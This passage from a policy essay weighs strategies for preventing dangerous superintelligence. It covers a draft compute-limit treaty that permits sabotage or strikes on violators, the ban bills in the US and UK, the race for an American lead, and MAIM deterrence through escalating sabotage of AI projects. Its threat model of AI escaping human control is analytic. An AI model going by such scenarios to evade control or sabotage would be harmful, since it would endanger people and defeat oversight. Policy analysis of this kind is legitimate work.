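The break-ins make it more plausible that a superintelligence would do serious harm while pursuing a task, but they provide much less evidence about whether people could stop it.

### The terms of the draft

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary. It limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

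| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless exempted |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned, unless exempted |
| Owning a cluster with the power of more than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

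These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting computing instead, with a margin for error.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore pass the lower threshold on undeclared chips, but would be slow to reach the upper one. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to place them in declared facilities. Whether inspectors could find hidden clusters is a separate question.

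The draft also restricts research, though Scher and colleagues admit that doing so is "normally a bad idea". The draft relies on an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which sixteen H100s could perform in nine days. A limit on computing alone would by then be mostly ineffective. Countries would therefore have to restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across scattered machines, and on better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, but the rest would be illegal to fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

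An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Either government could veto the body's actions. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could adopt or ignore them without a general vote. A council of two can decide quickly, and no halt would work without both members. To other countries, though, it would look much like the "AI cartel" that Perry World House described.

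The halt would still have to cover other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

Article XII sets out what members may do about violators, including countries that never joined. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and in most cases sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacker must publish its reasons, stop once the threat has gone, and not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. International law on the use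 of force is a separate obstacle to such attacks.

The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. But it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, which a weaker member could not do.

### A model just over the limit

Suppose Indonesia has joined the treaty, and its health ministry wants to train a model to advise nurses in Indonesian and Javanese. The training would use 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth above the limit, and take about two weeks on 1,000 H100s in a declared facility.

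The ministry could ask for an exemption, since the draft allows them for medical technology. The head of the technical body would have to consider the project safe, and either Washington or Beijing could block the exemption by objecting. A model that only read X-rays would have a good chance of approval, but one that could talk about anything would be a harder case, because the treaty is meant to hold back general ability.

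It could instead cut the training to 9 × 10²³ operations. It would then have to submit its code, let inspectors examine its data under supervision, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training in writing at the facility.

The cheapest choice would be to adapt an existing open model such as DeepSeek-V3, using no more than 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with two and a half times as much computation as the model Indonesia wanted to build, so it might give the nurses better advice. But Indonesia would depend on a foreign company's work for as long as the halt lasted, so a treaty meant to limit AI development would also determine how that development is shared among countries.

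If the ministry went ahead without permission, the project would count under the draft as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if it was only meant to help nurses. Another member could demand an explanation, and Indonesia would have to give one within five days. The Council could then order more monitoring, make Indonesia give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Bombing a data centre over a hospital chatbot would hardly be proportionate, but switching it off might be. Indonesia could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first, and Article XII would still apply to it.

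### How the halt would end

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving AI control problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong safeguards against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. This could take decades, and either member of the Council could prolong the restrictions by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met.

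The draft treaty is a moratorium, an agreed halt to a line of development for a time or until set conditions are met. The last stage in its suggested timetable is "safe implementation of superintelligence", so people are expected to build it eventually. A country that hoped for a posthuman future could sign without giving up that hope.

### Who wants a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, which researchers and public figures published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, also signed, although they agree on little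 else.

Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published an essay in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to develop it. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. That record is only partly encouraging, because nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and he thinks even one superintelligence would be too many.

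In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented an American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They propose to permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and seek agreements to stop superintelligence abroad. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it faces "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

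Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. For the next Congress, Casar now favours a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He hopes some Republicans will support the bill.

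Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. The campaign's draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, includes prison terms of up to life and requires progress towards an international ban. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies next year.

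*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government has refused to support the bill, although it is "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government help, so this one is more useful for putting pressure on ministers.

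### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compares banning superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had a working design yet, so lawmakers could not have known what to prohibit or which dangers to prevent. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and engineers made jets safe over the following decades by building them, investigating crashes and improving the designs. A ban in 1920 might have deprived the world of cheap long-distance travel without making anyone safer.

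The comparison is weaker now that AI has helped settle two Millennium Prize Problems and companies are openly pursuing superintelligence with enormous budgets. It also depends on engineers getting another try. A jet crash kills the people on board and leaves wreckage to study, but there might be nobody left to investigate if a superintelligence escaped control.

LeCun's argument about design is stronger. The draft's limits suit the current method of training large models on thousands of chips. They might not prevent superintelligence if it came from a very different method that needed little computing power. Scher and colleagues accept this, and would let the technical body extend the research restrictions to new methods. Inspectors would then have to look for researchers with new ideas, who are much harder to find than data centres.

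### Where to draw the line

Supporters of a ban do not agree on what superintelligence is. The draft agreement defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The British text covers AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The American bill also covers AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to strong AI than to superintelligence. In January, a peer told the House of Lords that people still dispute both the definition of superintelligence and whether it is achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

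A definition based on destructive power is also hard to apply, because the only conclusive test is to let the system attempt the destruction. All three texts therefore also restrict systems that show warning signs, but these criteria can be too broad. The American bill bans any system with one "precursor" trait, and the first listed is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors have said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw products already in use.

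Supporters can reply that laws often limit something measurable in place of the harm itself. Police test blood alcohol without having to prove that the driver would have crashed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although no particular danger begins at 151. The limit on training computing works the same way, and a company can calculate in advance whether it will comply. The limit will forbid some harmless training runs and allow some dangerous ones, as a speed limit does with driving.

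The draft may also have come late. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI now helps with the research. If that is right, the draft needs stronger rules on the use of existing models than it did a year ago.

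### What a halt would cost

If states had put the draft into force when it appeared in November 2025, Anthropic could not have developed the models that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The draft would still allow special-purpose medical AI, but a more capable general model might find treatments that nobody had thought to build a special tool for.

A rough calculation shows how long a halt could last before it did more harm than good. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a controllable superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. Suppose also that building it now carries a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 800 million lives, and that a halt would remove this risk entirely. A halt of up to about 27 years would then save more lives than were lost to the delay. If it removed only half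 the risk, the limit would be about 13 years. This counts only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay. Even so, a halt that lasted for decades would need to reduce the risk a great deal.

Having AI do the safety research could shorten the halt. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because the first systems capable enough to help might not be trustworthy, and people would struggle to check their answers. A government that already relied on such systems for other research would probably want to see them tried on safety research before agreeing to stop for decades.

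A treaty would also restrict freedom. Governments would track chips, monitor researchers' jobs and punish some publications, and a repressive state could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their reply depends on someone being able to control it, which their main argument gives us reason to doubt. If they are wrong and it can be controlled, their reply is still a good reason for a halt, because a superintelligence could give its owners power over everyone else.

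## The case for staying ahead or deterring rivals

A government that signs a treaty against superintelligence has to trust inspectors to catch a cheating rival in time. Some writers who agree that no authority stands above states think it would be reckless to rely on inspectors. Some of these writers want a democracy, or a coalition of democracies, to build superintelligence first. Others favour deterrence. They expect states to sabotage any rival that gets close, and want to make the sabotage predictable enough to keep the peace. Neither strategy requires states to agree on humanity's path.

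### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for US leadership in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, so he wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He also thought a lead would make the technology safer, because the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead by doing extra work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He argued that Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

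Supporters of staying ahead argue that a country can be careful only if it has a large enough lead. If the United States were 18 months ahead of China, it could stop for a year to study its most capable system and still finish first. With a lead of only two months, a ten-week pause would put China in front.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon took up the idea. In 2024 it called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

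The aftermath of that project is discouraging for Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States offered the Baruch Plan while it was still the only country with the bomb, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that superintelligence would give its owner far more leverage than a few early atomic bombs did, but that depends on how decisive the lead would be.

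The American lead is also short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. A company that stopped to work on safety might therefore fall behind an American competitor long before it fell behind a Chinese one. The country could use its lead for safety work only if the government made all the leading companies slow down together.

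Even then, a year may not be enough. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the group that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If that is right, no lead the United States is likely to have would give enough time for the safety work.

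### Why the honest side might lose by signing

Aschenbrenner thought an arms-control treaty would be unstable while the race was close, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Supporters of staying ahead add that China could cheat more easily than the United States. An American company that broke a treaty would risk exposure by its employees, journalists and Congress, while a Chinese laboratory would have much less to fear from its own employees, press and legislature.

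Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China when the two countries sign a two-year halt. American companies stop, but China secretly continues at half its normal speed, makes a year's progress, and ends the halt three months ahead. By complying, the United States would have lost its lead without becoming any safer.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share this suspicion but reject a race for leadership. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call a moratorium without verification "toothless". Armies want some of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as expert hacking, so each side would expect the other to keep working in secret.

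This is a good argument against a treaty that relies on promises. If inspections and penalties can be made to work, it is weaker against a draft that includes them, like that of Scher and colleagues. The argument also assumes that whoever cheated could control what they built, which Miotti and other supporters of a ban doubt.

### Washington in autumn 2026

Like Aschenbrenner, Donald Trump wants to keep the lead, but he shows little interest in giving any of it up. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that winning the AI race would itself help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In early October he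 was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported, although the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

At home, Trump chose self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump signed an order the same day that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's official term for AI in general, so the accord's title does not refer specifically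 to superhuman AI.

None of this would make American companies slow down at the dangerous moment, which is what Aschenbrenner wanted the lead for. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to stay ahead would be unlikely to do that.

Amodei's position is closer to Aschenbrenner's. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep the export controls. But he also wants democratic governments to set the pace of development and the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

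Rendall and colleagues see two further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. First, it works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and then either submits to American terms or is easy to disarm. Second, the plan guards against foreign dictators but would give someone in Washington the means to become a dictator.

### From spying to missiles

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues think that no great power would stand by while a rival built a machine that could dominate it. A government could not rely on the rival's promise to use the machine peacefully, so it would attack the project before it was finished. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

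The attacks would form an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how much of the research its AI systems do by themselves.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centres.
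5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The rival can back down at any step, and the early steps warn it that worse will follow.

In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), it threatens to strike first by sabotaging a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can deter a developer even if it couldn't identify the attacker, because expecting sabotage from somebody is reason enough to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last for some years, until states can move to one that they can verify.

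MAIM is also an argument against the commission's proposal. A project on that scale would need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. China would see them, guess their purpose and know where to attack. The first Manhattan Project didn't face this problem because its main sites were far beyond the range of German and Japanese bombers.

### What each side must be able to see

A government that would sabotage a rival has to know when the rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja would set that threshold at an "intelligence recursion", their term for a huge number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They expect that this is when a lead would grow fastest and people would be most likely to lose control.

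Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but a government needs spies or inspectors to learn whether the AIs inside are designing their successors or answering customers' emails. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies could do much of this monitoring at present because security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". They hope that chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections could later take over part of it.

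The rival must also know roughly which activities would provoke an attack, and believe that the other side has the means and the will to carry one out. Its data centres must stay exposed, because a government that buried them under a mountain would look as if it was preparing to escape deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

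Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that people who prefer deterrence to an American race should want American companies to forgo the strongest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments can see what they are doing. They should also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. But security that Chinese intelligence can easily breach may also be easy for criminals to breach, and a model could then reach people whom nobody can deter. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that AI skilled in hacking and virology could help terrorists cause a catastrophe.

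### Would sabotage be enough?

David Abecassis, who worked on the draft treaty, tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main objection is to the red line. Fully automated research might lead to a decisive advantage too quickly for anyone to react. Automation also increases gradually, so a developer could let AI do 60% of the research, then 70%, then 80%, without giving its rival an obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the US power grid.

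The example is less reassuring than it looks because a blackout is hard to miss, while a government might not learn for weeks that its rival had fully automated its research.

Abecassis also finds the argument circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But the state may need inspections first, to know when to carry out the threat. Spying can provide that information while security stays lax, but both governments and companies have good reasons to improve security.

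Sabotage may also slow a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In the war games that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both continue more slowly. He had not yet seen a game where even missile strikes halted AI development, though the games reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them.

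Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that the threat may not deter at all. A country that gives up its project loses it, and so does a country whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, going ahead is worth

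100 × (1 − *s*) − 10.

Even when sabotage works 80% of the time, going ahead is still worth +10 to the rival. Stopping becomes the better choice only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. The saboteur could strengthen the deterrent by adding punishment: if each successful attack also cost the rival a further 50 in ruined power stations or factories, the value of going ahead at an 80% success rate would fall to −30. But the threat would then extend to targets outside the project, and Abecassis thinks this makes deterrence much more dangerous.

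Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might go ahead. They think sabotage would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This is more modest than the usual claim for deterrence, and it leaves some kind of attack as the last step.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that MAIM could be as reliable as nuclear deterrence. In his later review, Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about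 a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a prediction, which is a separate question from whether it is desirable.

The estimates are personal guesses. Together they imply about a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China attacks on this scale and the United States refuses to back down, though Delaney does not calculate this figure. Not every such case would end in a major war, but a strategy meant to keep the peace would reach that point about two-thirds as often as it succeeded.

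Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see more and attackers have more time. This would bring deterrence close to the draft treaty, which also limits large collections of chips and permits force as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja also come closer to the treaty when they say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. The remaining disagreement is largely about order. Supporters of the treaty want states to agree on limits first and then enforce them, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to push states into agreeing.

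### Three risks, two strategies

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published their paper in October 2026, mainly as a warning to the United States. They argue that in a race to superintelligence, a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, and humans might lose control of AI. They also doubt that China is racing yet, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

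The risk of being overtaken is mainly an argument against racing. At most one country can win, and the United States might provoke a race that it then loses. Deterrence is meant to stop anyone from winning. It would leave the more restrained country behind only if a rival completed a project that spies had missed or sabotage had failed to stop.

The risk of war weighs against both strategies. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. This danger is greater under MAIM, whose early steps rely on secret sabotage. The United States and China could fight over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

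Rendall and colleagues are not sure that states would attack to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless computing. But they think a government that could see an intelligence explosion under way might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of attack would then be least convincing early on, when the rival could still back down easily, and most convincing when both sides were close to panic.

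Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer MAIM's critics by arguing that the dangers blamed on it come from the race itself, and that states would spy on and sabotage one another even if nobody had named the practice. Clear warnings and agreed red lines would probably make war less likely than it would be in an uncontrolled race. But if governments are not yet thinking about bombing data centres, a doctrine that leads them to prepare for it could make war more likely.

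Loss of control is the strongest argument against racing. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever takes the biggest gamble. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* itself on this point. Just as some people during the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red", Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

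Deterrence should reduce this risk if it keeps everyone away from fully automated research, but it could also increase the risk. A developer under attack might move to hidden sites, tell outsiders less and hurry to finish. An attacker that tampered with training to slow a model's development might leave the developer with a system it understood even less.

Rendall and colleagues prefer that countries share methods for aligning a superintelligence, which they can do without a treaty. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so whoever finds a way to align one has a reason to share it. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries may be more reluctant to share alignment methods, because a model that reliably does what its owner wants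 is also a more useful weapon.

### Slowing down alone

A leader could also slow down without asking anyone else to do the same. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

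The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Only the training run has stopped, so Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, and the run will benefit from whatever they find.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a less dramatic measure that may do more, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. The group's forecasting model suggests that if developers did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On generous assumptions, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three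 and a half to five months.

These forecasts are very uncertain. They also measure only delay, and six weeks of better security could still prevent a theft. But they suggest that one company acting alone can do little to slow AI, and that a rule for all American companies would delay it by months.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether months are enough. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", a hopeful view that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains he asserts more than he argues for. Amodei also considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American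 companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, and it would gain about a year at most unless the United States also slowed China down.

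## The case against choosing one path for everyone

A treaty, an American lead and mutual sabotage could each work without an agreement on what humanity should become. Governments also have good reasons not to seek such an agreement.

### Why people would not agree

Faggella thinks agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible". In his Emerj essay, he also asks people to admit that values have no universal "right" answer and to live with that permanently. If he is right, delegates at a world conference on humanity's goals could not discover the correct goal. They could only strike a bargain, or one side could impose its view on the rest.

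In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives three reasons why disagreement might shrink with time. Many disputes that look moral may really be about facts, which research can settle. If there are moral truths that people can find by reasoning, they may come to agree on them as physicists agree on physics. Even if there are none, people who all reflect carefully on their values might reach the same conclusions. The first reason is the easiest to believe, but it applies only to disputes about facts. A woman who opposes brain implants because she fears strokes may change her mind if a trial shows they are safe, while a woman who thinks implants make people less human probably won't. All three processes would take a long time, which is a reason to put off choosing a destination.

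### A mistake that nobody could correct

Aristotle thought harder about ethics than almost anyone of his time, but he defended slavery. If a world council had fixed humanity's goals in his day, it might have written slavery into them. People today probably hold some views that will look as bad to their descendants.

Bad values have eventually given way because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and foreigners show that other ways of living work. Strong AI could remove some of these checks. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, could store a detailed record of their makers' values without errors, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. A civilisation that relied on such systems to make and enforce its laws might keep the same values for as long as it lasted.

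The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, describes how this could go wrong under a worldwide totalitarian government. Many East Germans could see from West German television that people lived better across the border. Under a world tyranny there would be no other country to watch. The government could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it survive, since forbidding all change is simpler than working out which changes threaten the regime.

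A liberal singleton of the kind Bostrom describes could avoid this, but people would have to trust it to stay liberal after they lost the power to replace it.

A single chosen path would also make control of the choice extremely valuable. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, warns against building one set of values into powerful AI systems, because he expects people to fight over whoever or whatever holds that power. If governments created a body to choose humanity's future and so prevent a war, it would attract the same struggle, and they might go to war over who ran it.

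### Adapting as change arrives

Governments have less need to choose a destination if they can deal with problems as they appear. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them on patients, which takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

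Kapoor and colleagues do not want to protect present institutions from all change. They criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. In medicine, they would ask how to make drug trials faster and more efficient. They also want much more work on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

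They write about AI policy, not humanity's ultimate future, but their view weakens the case for settling that future now. If AI transforms medicine over twenty years, countries don't have to decide whether people should live forever before changing their rules for drug trials. One country can loosen its rules while others wait to see whether patients suffer.

The obstacles they describe will slow some uses of AI more than others. A new drug needs volunteers, doctors and a regulator's approval, but a hacker who steals a capable model needs none of these, and an army at war may skip most of its usual checks. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's skill at tasks with checkable answers and at open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is a task with a checkable answer, so dangerous uses may arrive sooner than many useful ones.

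Nielsen argues that societies adapt quickly when customers can see a danger and it threatens them personally. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, its sales collapsed and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. He calls this kind of correction a safety loop, and says it works badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over many people.

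Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs, which were much safer in a kitchen. Scientists took decades to learn that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and no customer had a reason to pay extra to protect it. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations ratified. It helped that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had already been looking for substitutes and could profit from the change. Communist and capitalist governments joined without agreeing on much beyond the ozone layer.

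Nielsen does not expect this to be enough for superintelligence, which he fears will speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that a small group could use to cause a catastrophe. There may be no defence against some of these methods. He therefore thinks the world will probably need more surveillance, and asks whether people can design it so that it does not lead to tyranny.

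He takes DNA synthesis as an example. The companies that make about 80% of synthetic DNA voluntarily check orders against a list of dangerous germs, although a skilled customer can evade the checks. One proposal is to keep an encrypted record of every order. If an engineered germ started an epidemic, an independent authority could unlock the matching record, much as a judge issues a search warrant. Companies could not freely browse their customers' research. Such a system would restrict what people can make but leave them free to disagree about what biology is for.

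Nielsen is undecided between a posthuman world with many kinds of minds and a precautionary world that radically slows dangerous technology. He finds that many of the best near-term actions are the same in both. Because he takes both futures seriously, his finding is strong support for starting with limits.

### When competition does the choosing

The best reply to these arguments is that humanity may end up on a path even if nobody chooses one. Assadi, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

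Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they usually won fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although no one had decided that humanity should.

A modern version might begin with ten equally rich countries whose citizens all want people to run their companies and ministries. Each country could hand management over to AI and raise its economic growth from 3% to 5% a year, but the citizens think the extra growth isn't worth losing their say in how they live. After a recession, one government hands over management anyway. In 36 years its economy is twice as large as each of the others, and it can afford an army twice the size.

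Suppose that losing human management costs a country 3 points, even after counting the extra wealth. Getting ahead of its rivals is worth 5 points, and falling behind them costs 8. Each country then faces these results:

| | Rivals keep human managers | Rivals hand over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps human managers | 0 | −8 |
| It hands over to AI | +2 | −3 |

Each country scores higher by handing over, whatever its rivals do. All ten therefore hand over, and each ends at −3 when they could all have stayed at 0.

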